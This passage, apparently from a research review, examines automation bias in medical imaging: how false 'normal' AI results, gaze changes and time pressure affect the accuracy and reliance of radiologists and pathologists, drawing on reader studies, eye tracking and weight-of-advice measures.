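Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied this concern before modern AI, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). The computer-aided detection (CAD) program they studied placed prompts on suspicious areas of mammograms (breast X-rays). A larger trial had found that the program had no significant effect on readers' average sensitivity or specificity, but the trial included too few cancers that the program missed to show how readers responded to them.

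The researchers therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's output. On cancers for which the program gave no prompts, only 21% of their decisions were correct. Because this was so low, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the program, and that group was correct on 46%.

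Part of the gap may be unrelated to the program, because the two groups contained different people and the researchers had not assigned them at random. The unaided group also did better on cancers that the program had marked correctly, by 90% to 81%, and sent more healthy women for further tests, so its members may have been readier to recall patients. But the gap was 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers and only nine on correctly marked ones, and a general difference in caution does not easily explain why the first gap was so much wider.

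Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. Based on their judgements, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on the mammogram, including four of the nine unmarked ones. After excluding these six, decisions on the unmarked cancers were 33% correct with the program and 54% correct without it. The difference was still statistically significant, but it came from only five cancers.

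All the readers in the first group had used the program in the earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion as before, although it had missed many more. They had carried over their trust from the earlier trial.

In a more recent mammography experiment, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions from a simulated AI sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy. A 2026 breast screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, offers a partial counterexample. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a human. But the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its wrong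 opinions were presumably false alarms. Readers who are good at rejecting a mark they can inspect may still be poor at questioning a film with no mark on it.

### A rough sense of scale

In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, false "Normal" labels led the radiologists to get wrong between 18% and 31% of the readings they would have got right unaided. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 20% risk of disease, a clinician reading unaided would have found about 16 of the AI's misses if the clinician's and the AI's errors were independent, and about seven if their errors overlapped heavily. If false "Normal" results misled clinicians as often as they misled those radiologists, the AI would cause three to five misses per 1,000 patients with independent errors, and one or two with heavy overlap. If the disease affected 1% of patients instead of 20%, these numbers would be 20 times smaller.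 The estimates give only an order of magnitude, because they apply the behaviour of five radiologists on four films to different people and different diseases. They also leave out the diagnoses that AI helps clinicians make.

### Why agreement in routine practice proves little

Hospitals that already use AI have far more data than any reader study, but most of it records how often doctors agree with the AI, which doesn't show whether they deferred to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, with and without a real AI model. In 93 readings, the pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI. They had already been wrong without it in 81 of those, and had switched from a correct diagnosis in only 12, so counting all 93 as automation bias would have overstated the problem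 almost eightfold.

Comparing readers' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong is also an unreliable way to measure automation bias. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 mammography pilot, radiologists' decisions were correct 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some of that drop may be automation bias, but the two figures come from different images, and the ones the AI got wrong were probably harder for the radiologists too.

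The largest field study here, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at a US hospital system. About half of the scans predate the system's AI tool, which was introduced between 2019 and 2022. The tool was a commercial product, but the readers were radiologists and the images were not chest radiographs. On average, radiologists agreed with 97.2% of the AI's negative results and 84.1% of its positive ones. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept a negative result more readily than a positive one.

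Radiologists who ignored the AI could produce almost the same figures. About 10% of the scans showed an embolism, so 1,000 such scans would include about 100 with one. An AI with a sensitivity of 88%, the average across published studies that the researchers cite, would correctly flag 88 of those 100 and miss 12. At an assumed specificity of 98%, which makes it flag about as many scans as the real tool did, it would wrongly flag 18 of the other 900 and correctly clear 882. A perfect radiologist who never looked at the AI result would agree with 83.0% of its positives (88 of 106) and 98.7% of its negatives (882 of 894).

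A radiologist who copied every negative result without looking at the scan would agree with 100% of them, only 1.3 percentage points more than one who read every scan independently and without error. Ordinary human error could easily hide that difference, even though it includes all 12 missed embolisms. The 97.2% agreement rate therefore does not show whether radiologists were deferring to the AI or checking it.

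Changes over time are a little more informative. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or become less critical, and the researchers say their data fit both explanations. Disagreement with negative results stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. The share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed an embolism rose only from 10.11% to 10.25% after the AI was introduced. If radiologists had increasingly deferred to false negatives, both figures should have fallen, so there is no obvious sign of a large effect. But there could be a small one, and extra diagnoses prompted by correct AI alerts could have offset missed ones.

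Follow-up scans do not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism despite a negative AI result. In 54% of these cases, both the radiologist and the AI found no embolism on the second scan. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. An embolism that both missed is even harder to find, because 96.5% of patients whom both had cleared had no second scan within 30 days.

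Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to seek better evidence of cause and effect. The hospitals adopted the tool at different dates, and patients were matched with radiologists more or less by chance. This would let the researchers compare similar patients whose scans were read with and without AI, and check whether those in the AI group were more likely to return with an embolism missed on the first scan.

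## Why does a "normal" label change what a clinician sees and decides?

A clinician can miss a pneumothorax on a film labelled "No Finding Detected" in two ways. They may never look directly at the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung, or they may see the line but decide it is a skin fold because the software marked nothing there. The answer is wrong either way, so a count of errors cannot show which happened.

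The two cases need different remedies. Searching the whole film would help in the first, but in the second the clinician has already looked in the right place and needs a reason to trust what is there. Researchers try to tell the two apart with eye tracking, in which a camera records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. *Follow My Eye* (2022) describes an early example from 1981, in which Carmody and colleagues tracked four radiologists who searched chest films for lung nodules and pressed a key whenever they found one. How a radiologist scanned the film seemed to influence which nodules they missed.

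When a reader looks at a nodule but does not report it, gaze data cannot show whether they failed to recognise it as abnormal or deliberately dismissed it.

### Checking a box and checking an empty film

A reader can check a box that the software draws by looking inside it, but confirming a "no abnormality" label means searching the whole film for every target finding. If there are four target findings and the film is divided into 12 areas, that makes 48 small checks, compared with one for a box. Doing all 48 is the same work as reading the film unaided, so the label saves effort only if the reader skips some of them.

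In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found some support for the idea that the effort of checking automated advice matters. They reviewed experiments published between 1983 and 2015 in which people worked with automated aids that led to errors. Of 890 papers, 40 met their criteria, and only six of those were about health care. They found automation bias even when people had a single task, contrary to the prevailing view that it arises only when people do several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and automated advice that was laborious to check, as reading an emergency film does. But the experiments differed widely, and few reported whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it.

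*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested whether people rely more on software when a task is harder. Participants used software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, and they overlooked errors that it failed to flag, much as a clinician might overlook disease on a radiograph that the AI hasn't marked. They did so no more often when the researchers made the task more complex or interrupted them. The effort of checking may still explain why people rely on a negative result at all, but this experiment is evidence against the idea that harder tasks always increase that reliance.

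### Other explanations and what they predict

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that people with several tasks watch the automated one less closely and attend more to the others. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention. They found this bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

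If the theory is right, readers should look at less of the film, or look less often, when the label is negative. They should do this equally whether the label is correct or wrong, because they cannot tell the difference, and this second prediction makes the theory easier to test.

A reader might also search normally at first but stop too soon. In an eye-tracking study by Kundel and colleagues, which *Follow My Eye* also describes, readers located 57% of cancers within the first second. Readers who stopped early would still find most of those cancers but would miss lesions that take longer to find.

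Anchoring would produce a different pattern of errors. A reader who starts from "normal" and adjusts too little could search the entire film and look directly at the disease, but would want more evidence before calling a shadow abnormal. They would still recognize obvious disease but miss disease that is faint or ambiguous.

The last explanation is that clinicians feel they share responsibility with the AI. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who accept automated advice and stop looking for evidence may be leaving the decision to the machine, reportedly most often when the advice is that a case is normal. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the researcher Jessie Gommers recommends that radiologists using AI feel accountable for their own decisions. If this explanation is right, clinicians are likely to check more carefully when they expect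 to be held responsible for a missed abnormality.

The limited evidence does not clearly support that account. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists did not miss fewer cancers when they believed the AI result would stay on file. Accountability may even make disagreement feel riskier. In a survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode an AI recommendation (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). A radiologist with that worry might agree with a "normal" label even after a thorough search.

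### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

The most direct measurements of gaze when AI misses disease come from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product from Lunit. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and displayed a prompt on any that scored at least 10.

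The advice came from a real AI system, but the researchers chose cases on which it was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 others. It was right about 26 cases with cancer and six without. The researchers confirmed the diagnoses using pathology results or three years of follow-up.

Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 10 unaided and five or six with AI (median sensitivity 71% and 39%, respectively). The readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI than without it (0.44 vs. 0.47, p = 0.03).

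Wrong prompts did not make readers recall more healthy women. On the 14 false-positive cases, readers recalled fewer with AI, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This fits the idea that a mark is easier to check than its absence, but a low score beside a suspicious area may also reassure a reader, much as an unmarked image does. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the 10 readers marked for recall unaided and only two marked with AI. The AI had drawn three prompts on it, but none scored above 35.

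Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". In Pesapane's account, the reassuring AI output made readers look less often, and for less time, at the cases with cancer. The evidence that they looked for less time is doubtful. The eye-tracking study's abstract does report shorter fixations with AI (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56), but on the false-positive cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also assigns the result to false positives, while AuntMinnie lists it under false negatives.

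### Can such a small change in gaze explain so many missed cancers?

The fixation rate fell by about 6%, but the median reader's sensitivity fell by almost half. A simple model shows how badly these match. Suppose a reader finds a cancer only if at least one useful glance lands on it, and that useful glances land at random. If m is the average number of useful glances per cancer, then:

Sensitivity = 1 − e^(−m)

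A sensitivity of 71% requires m to be about 1.24. Reducing m by 6%, to 1.16, lowers sensitivity only to about 69%. For sensitivity to fall to 39%, m would have to drop by 60%, to about 0.49.

An average could hide a larger change in one part of the image. AuntMinnie reports that cases without prompts took a median of 25 seconds to read, so a difference of 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation in that time. The fall in sensitivity would make sense if the lost fixation were always the one that would have landed on the cancer, but readers can't selectively avoid an unmarked cancer because they don't know where it is.

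The count may also leave out many fixations. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), readers made about 2.9 fixations per second while looking at chest films, roughly six times the rate in the mammography study. Taib and colleagues probably counted only long fixations or those in certain areas, so a 6% change in their count could correspond to a larger or smaller change in the whole search.

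The fall in sensitivity could also have caused the difference in gaze, rather than resulted from it. A reader who recognises a cancer is likely to look back at it and compare it with the other view of the same breast. Readers with AI recognised fewer cancers, so they had fewer reasons to look again. If readers made only two or three extra fixations for each cancer they recognised, the fall in sensitivity would account for the whole difference in gaze.

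Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. That is easier to explain if readers' decisions affected their gaze, rather than the reverse. If an unmarked film made readers search less, they should also have searched less when it was correctly unmarked. But the study had only six correctly unmarked cases, so it could easily have missed this.

The readers' decisions better explain at least part of the drop. They recalled fewer women in both sets of cases where the AI was wrong, which raised specificity and lowered sensitivity. In a standard model of such decisions, a reader recalls a woman when suspicion passes a cut-off, and suspicion follows a bell curve across cases. The rise in specificity from 21% to 39% corresponds to raising the cut-off by about 0.53 standard deviations. The same change would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about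 51%, which accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points in the drop.

This rough calculation uses medians from two different sets of images. It suggests that much of the loss came from how the readers judged what they saw, but it does not show why they became more reluctant to recall. The AI's low scores and unmarked areas may have raised their cut-off for recall, or they may have become more cautious about recalls between the two rounds for some other reason.

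The readers had little previous experience with AI, according to Hall. Long use of a reliable tool may increase automation bias, but these readers were apparently affected without it.

### Gaze on chest radiographs

Readers can search less of an image and still become more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists as they read mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. A narrower search leads to a missed diagnosis only when the disease is in the part the reader neglected.

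In the Japanese experiment with simulated boxes, Matsumoto and colleagues took a first look at the same question on chest films by measuring how much of the lungs each radiologist's gaze crossed. On films with a correctly boxed nodule, coverage was 10.5 percentage points higher with the display than without it. But the session with the display came first, so the radiologists may have searched more simply because the films and the task were new to them.

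A more revealing case is the one radiologist who did much worse with the display on the 12 films with an unboxed nodule. On the eight of those films with usable gaze data from both sessions, the radiologist's median lung coverage was 61.6% with the display and 41.4% without it, so this reader searched more of the lungs with the display while missing more nodules.

Comparing films within the session that used the display avoids the problem of session order. The same radiologist's gaze travelled a median of 4,026 pixels on unboxed films with a nodule and 2,230 pixels on unboxed films without one. Neither set had a box to follow, so something on the films with nodules seems to have prompted a longer look. Yet the radiologist called most of the films with nodules clear, which fits dismissal better than a failure to search.

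These figures still come from only one reader and eight films. The appendix that reports them also appears to have the labels of the two sessions swapped, so this description follows the order in the paper's main table, in which the display came first.

Khoobi and colleagues studied readers' gaze at University Hospital Aachen in Germany between July and December 2024. They recruited four novices, including two medical students, and four trainee radiologists with more experience. Each reader reported the same 35 bedside chest films from intensive care in three ways: by writing free text, by filling in a template of findings, and by correcting a template that a real AI model had already filled in. They measured how long the readers' eyes rested on each film.

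| Readers | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| More experienced trainees | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The novices' figures are limited evidence that AI makes inexperienced readers search less, because the difference between the two templates was not statistically significant and all eight readers used the three formats in the same order. Some of the fall in searching may reflect practice, especially since the readers saw the same films each time.

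The template itself probably changed how readers searched. It had entries for an enlarged heart, congestion, effusion, opacities and atelectasis, but not for pneumothorax. Readers concentrated on the places where the listed findings appear and tended to look less at the lung apices, the tops of the lungs. A fixed list can therefore steer readers away from other disease even without AI, and an AI tool also has a fixed list of target findings.

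Even in the template without AI, every entry started as "none" or "normal", so a reader who changed nothing submitted a normal report. Some of the apparent effect of AI could therefore come from having a default answer that is easier to accept than to change.

Looking less also did not make these readers less accurate. Their agreement with expert radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 with the plain template to 0.71 with the AI. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers must have changed some correct suggestions. The researchers had told them the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight reported low trust in it. This looks more like automation neglect than automation bias, so spending less time looking at the films is not a reliable sign that a reader trusts the software too much.

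### When the AI and the reader are both wrong

A wrong "normal" label can do harm even if it doesn't change the doctor's reading of the film. Suppose a doctor overlooks a rib fracture but feels unsure about the film. If the AI finds nothing either, the doctor may stop worrying and not ask a colleague or order a CT scan. The doctor would have missed the fracture on the film anyway, so the AI didn't cause that miss, but its result removed the doubt that might have led the doctor to find the fracture.

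This false reassurance could be common. In Damar and Yaman's emergency study, a physician who checked the AI result after each miss would have been falsely reassured in about a quarter of those misses.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, show that AI can change readers' confidence more than their answers. Ten radiology residents in Romania read mammograms of 223 breasts, first unaided and four weeks later with a commercial AI tool. They rated their suspicion on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale, and their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second session they could also see their first answers.

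The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with high confidence, a score of 4 or 5, rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. However, the residents did get better at identifying the breasts that experts found suspicious enough to consider a biopsy.

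In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence. They attributed 83.4% of these changes to trusting the AI over their own first judgement and 5.5% to the AI highlighting something they had overlooked. The first figure may exaggerate how much they deferred to the AI. They could choose only those two reasons or "other or unclear", so a resident who became more confident because the AI agreed with them might have picked "trust in AI" as the closest option.

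After the AI reported no findings, the residents lowered their suspicion category in 67 readings and raised it in 12. Some of the 67 changes may have been correct, and the study does not show how many led to a missed cancer. But the residents sometimes lowered their suspicion because of a tool that had analysed less of the evidence than they had. The AI analysed only the flat mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, a set of thin image slices through the breast.

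The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence could have come from seeing them a second time. The residents changed their category in 23.3% of the readings where their initial confidence was lowest and 3.6% of those where it was highest. A reader who is unsure has good reason to consult another opinion, but also has less reason to reject that opinion when it is wrong.

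Radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues reported a similar preference for agreement. They worked for a US teleradiology service, which reads scans remotely, and used a commercial AI tool for detecting brain bleeds on CT. Of the 65 who responded, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only 3.1% said they did when it conflicted with their first impression.

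Trusting the AI mainly when it agrees with the doctor protects against automation bias only if the doctor has already formed an impression. A doctor who sees "normal" first and then searches less may never notice the disease, and so has no reason to disagree with the AI. It is also a poor way to use the AI, because it gives the tool little chance to correct the doctor's mistakes and makes the doctor surer of the mistakes they both make.

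Only four of the 65 radiologists (6.2%) said they looked less carefully after a negative AI result, and none of the 23 neuroradiologists did. But people are poor judges of how carefully they search, and radiologists may be reluctant to admit taking less care. Fewer than half of these radiologists agreed that the tool rarely missed important bleeding, and only 18.5% found its false alarms acceptably infrequent. Readers who trust their tool more might answer differently.

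### What remains inferred for chest films

Bernstein and colleagues showed that radiologists sometimes abandon correct chest readings after a false "Normal" result, but their data cannot tell us whether the label shortened the search or changed the radiologists' judgement. The best chest-film evidence for changed judgement comes from a single Japanese radiologist, who searched more but found less. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a deliberate decision to defer to the displayed result.

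Evidence that negative results reduce attention to chest films is weaker, because the Aachen study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the template and of practice. Early stopping and the effort of checking are explanations inferred from other tasks. The only evidence for shared responsibility is an inconclusive comparison by Bernstein and colleagues. False reassurance is plausible for any film that both the doctor and the software misread, but the measurements of confidence come from mammography and the survey concerned head CT. None of the gaze studies tested emergency clinicians, who may have examined the patient first and so have their own reasons to search a particular part of the film.

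## Does time pressure make clinicians rely more on the AI result?

Time pressure and the AI result can each shorten a clinician's read. A doctor with a full waiting room may have only ten seconds for a chest film, while one with two minutes may choose to stop after ten seconds because the screen shows "No Finding Detected". The two effects can combine on a busy shift, since a label that seems to settle the matter is most useful to a doctor in a hurry.

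The research protocol *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* distinguishes a time constraint, which is any deadline, from time pressure, which is the stress of having too little time. For example, a ten-second limit is a time constraint, but it puts no time pressure on someone who needs only five seconds.

In the most relevant medical experiment, experts working under time pressure gave an AI's estimates more weight, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement because of the AI. This only partly supports the assumption of many doctors that time pressure worsens automation bias. Rohan Khera and colleagues, for example, expected clinicians' usual time pressures to compound the errors that automation bias causes, in an editorial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

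### Reading faster when the AI finds nothing

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital between September and December 2021. The radiologists read 18,680 chest films in their daily work, with no set time limit. They could see the results of a commercial AI product for two of the four months but not for the other two.

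On films where the AI found no abnormality, radiologists took a mean of 10.8 seconds with the AI result in view and 13.1 seconds without it. On films where the AI found something, the times were about the same, at 18.6 seconds with the result and 18.4 without. This may be because radiologists had to judge and describe what the AI had marked.

Reading AI-negative films faster may be efficient, since a long second look is less likely to find anything. The recorded times also included writing the report, so some of the saving may have come from radiologists hesitating less before writing "normal" after a complete search. But the same two-second saving could come from an incomplete search, such as one that skipped the lung apices.

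Shin and colleagues did not measure misses, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The average reading time would also barely reflect the few dangerous cases in which the AI had missed disease, because most of the 5,699 AI-negative films in the months with AI were probably free of the target findings.

The time saved was small. At 2.2 seconds a film, it was about three and a half hours over two months, or roughly 20 minutes for each radiologist. Some of the saving may also reflect which films the radiologists read. The AI's score appeared on the worklist, so they could pick out easy films, and 62.6% of films were AI-negative in the months with AI, compared with 55.5% in the months without it. The researchers also excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, which may have included some of the most careful ones. For all emergency films together, the mean reading time fell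 only from 14.3 to 13.8 seconds, which could be chance.

Radiologists read more slowly with AI in a health-screening study by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*. Three radiologists, one at each of three South Korean centres, took a median of 14 seconds per film in November 2019 and 19 seconds in August 2020, after the centres had introduced an earlier version of the study's AI software. The AI result was on a separate image, which the radiologists had to check before finishing each report.

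These findings conflict less than they seem to. The software flagged 343 of the 2,770 films that the screening radiologists reported as normal, and examining and rejecting those marks takes time. The researchers did not give separate reading times for AI-negative films, so they may have missed a saving there. The radiologists did not accept every negative result. They reported an abnormality on 59 of 2,486 AI-negative films, though it is unknown how many other abnormal films they overlooked.

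*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a mammography experiment in which AI cut the mean reading time per examination from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%, as one would expect if readers became more willing to call an examination clear. For chest films, EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which some radiologists read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI but were no more accurate.

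### Pathologists against a ten-second clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model's estimates in view. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

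The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. This was equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates each). With AI, experts also corrected 29 estimates they had got wrong alone.

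The 7% is too low a measure of how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. Wrong advice could not overturn a correct judgement in those cases, so the share overturned must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

#### How much weight the experts gave the AI

A count of overturned judgements ignores smaller shifts towards the AI. Psychologists measure these with the weight of advice:

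Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI says 60%, and the expert's final answer is 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.5, because the expert moved halfway to the AI's answer. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its answer. It can also fall outside that range, since a final answer of 70% would give 1.25 and 10% would give −0.25.

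Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

Reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This also gives 0.5 in the first example, but it ignores direction. An expert who moved away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, would score 0.17 and appear to have relied on it slightly.

Mean reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, in a statistical test. For overturned judgements alone, it rose from 0.58 to 0.65, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

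The errors in the overturned judgements were also larger under the time limit, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin, because each average comes from only 19 judgements that varied widely, and a rough calculation from the published spread suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Across all estimates made with AI, the average error hardly changed, at 12.2 points with the time limit and 11.7 without.

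#### When extra reliance is reasonable

Relying more on the AI under time pressure is not necessarily automation bias. Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points when the countdown was running. Their own estimates had become less reliable, so it made sense to give the AI's estimates more weight.

If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best way to combine them is to weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The countdown multiplied the experts' squared error by about (15.29 / 13.55)², or 1.27, so the ratio of the AI's weight to the expert's should rise by the same factor, from 0.48 to 0.52 without the countdown to 0.54 to 0.46 with it. The experts did give the AI a weight of 0.54 under the countdown.

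The exact match is partly luck, since reliance scores only roughly approximate these weights. The calculation also cannot show whether 0.48 was the right weight to start with. But the increase is about what one would expect from experts who knew that haste had made them less accurate.

Some of the rise may come from how reliance was measured. Few people give the same estimate two weeks apart. This version of the formula counts any change as some reliance on the AI, even when the expert ignored it. If hurried estimates vary more, the score will rise even if the AI has no more influence. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

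### Adapting the measure to a "no abnormality" label

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate towards the advice they receive. When the advice is "No Finding Detected" rather than a number, a doctor who saw a pneumothorax can either keep the diagnosis, which scores 0, or drop it, which scores 1. The average score over many such disagreements is the share of these diagnoses that the doctor drops. If the AI result is negative on 40 films where the doctor saw a pneumothorax, and the doctor drops the diagnosis on ten of them, the weight of advice is 0.25.

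The formula divides by zero when the doctor and the AI agree from the start, so it cannot detect cases where a doctor sees the AI's "normal" result first and then misses the pneumothorax. Only a comparison with unaided readings can reveal those cases.

A finer measure would ask doctors for the probability of disease before and after they see the label. Researchers could then compare the change with the one that the negative likelihood ratio justifies:

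Weight of a negative result = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / ln(LR−)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 0.146, a negative result should lower a 50% suspicion to 12.7%, and a doctor who makes exactly that change has a weight of 1. A doctor who goes down only to 30% has a weight of 0.44 (automation neglect), and one who goes down to 5% has a weight of 1.53 (automation bias). The correct weight is still 1 under time pressure, because a rushed doctor's uncertainty is already part of the starting probability. This holds only if the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's.

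### More reliance without more AI-induced misses

Time pressure also changes how many correct readings the AI result could overturn. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the AI missed disease in 26, and an unaided clinician would have found it in about 16 of those. If the "normal" label leads the clinician to drop a quarter of these diagnoses, it causes about four misses.

Now suppose the clinician is rushed and would find only 13 of the 26 unaided. If the clinician then reverses four of those correct readings because of the AI label, the share overturned rises from 25% to 31%, but the number of AI-induced misses is still four. The total number of diseased films missed rises from 14 to 17. The number of AI-induced misses can therefore stay the same while reliance on the AI increases and care gets worse. This may have happened in the pathology experiment, where the experts' unaided estimates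 were less accurate under the time limit but the number of overturned judgements was the same.

To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of time pressure, a study needs unaided readings made under the same time limit as the AI-aided ones. If researchers compared rushed readings with AI to unhurried readings without it, they would blame the AI for errors caused by the rush.

### Why laboratory studies disagree

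Most experiments on time pressure and automation have used people without medical training. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence that people depend more on automation when time is short. In a companion study, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

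By contrast, Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as finding that people may rely less on a system when time is critical. Participants in its two experiments had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit lowered performance with or without the aid when the automated advice came before the participants' own search, but only among people working without an aid when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, although it would be expected to if it had made people follow a highly reliable aid more closely.

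A related experiment suggests some reasons for the disagreement. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in each image. The novices uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they had searched. In half of the trials, the novices had a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time.

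Accuracy fell from 90.4% with the longer limit to 83.7% with the shorter one, mainly because rushed participants missed more weapons. On images without a weapon, participants searched less when they had the aid, and the shorter limit did not strengthen that effect. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier drone studies put people under much more severe time pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. The luggage aid was also less accurate than participants working alone, so they had little to gain from following it.

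This experiment provides little evidence about false negatives, because each participant saw only two. A failure to answer in time also counted as "no weapon", which would by itself produce more misses under the shorter limit. Emergency departments have a similar default, since an abnormality the doctor doesn't notice in time usually goes untreated, at least until the radiologist's report arrives.

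In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) made the task harder for people than for a simulated automated system. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from the system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed it on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view.

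Most of that difference seems to arise because participants who saw the faces only briefly were wrong more often, and so disagreed with the system more often, rather than because they deferred to it more. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, the study's averages imply that participants initially disagreed with it on about 39% of trials after 2 seconds and 35% after 10. Nearly all changes of answer were towards the system's, so by this estimate participants switched to its answer in about 45% of disagreements after 2 seconds and 42% after 10.

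The system's errors misled people at every time limit. On trials where the system was wrong, accuracy fell from the first answer to the final one by 44% after a 2-second view, 45% after a 5-second view and 31% after a 10-second view. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but each person had only two such trials at each limit, so it remains unclear whether time pressure makes people accept more errors.

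Participants' confidence affected their reliance on the system more than time pressure did. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of trials where their first answer was a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had felt certain. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance indirectly, by making clinicians less sure of what the radiograph shows.

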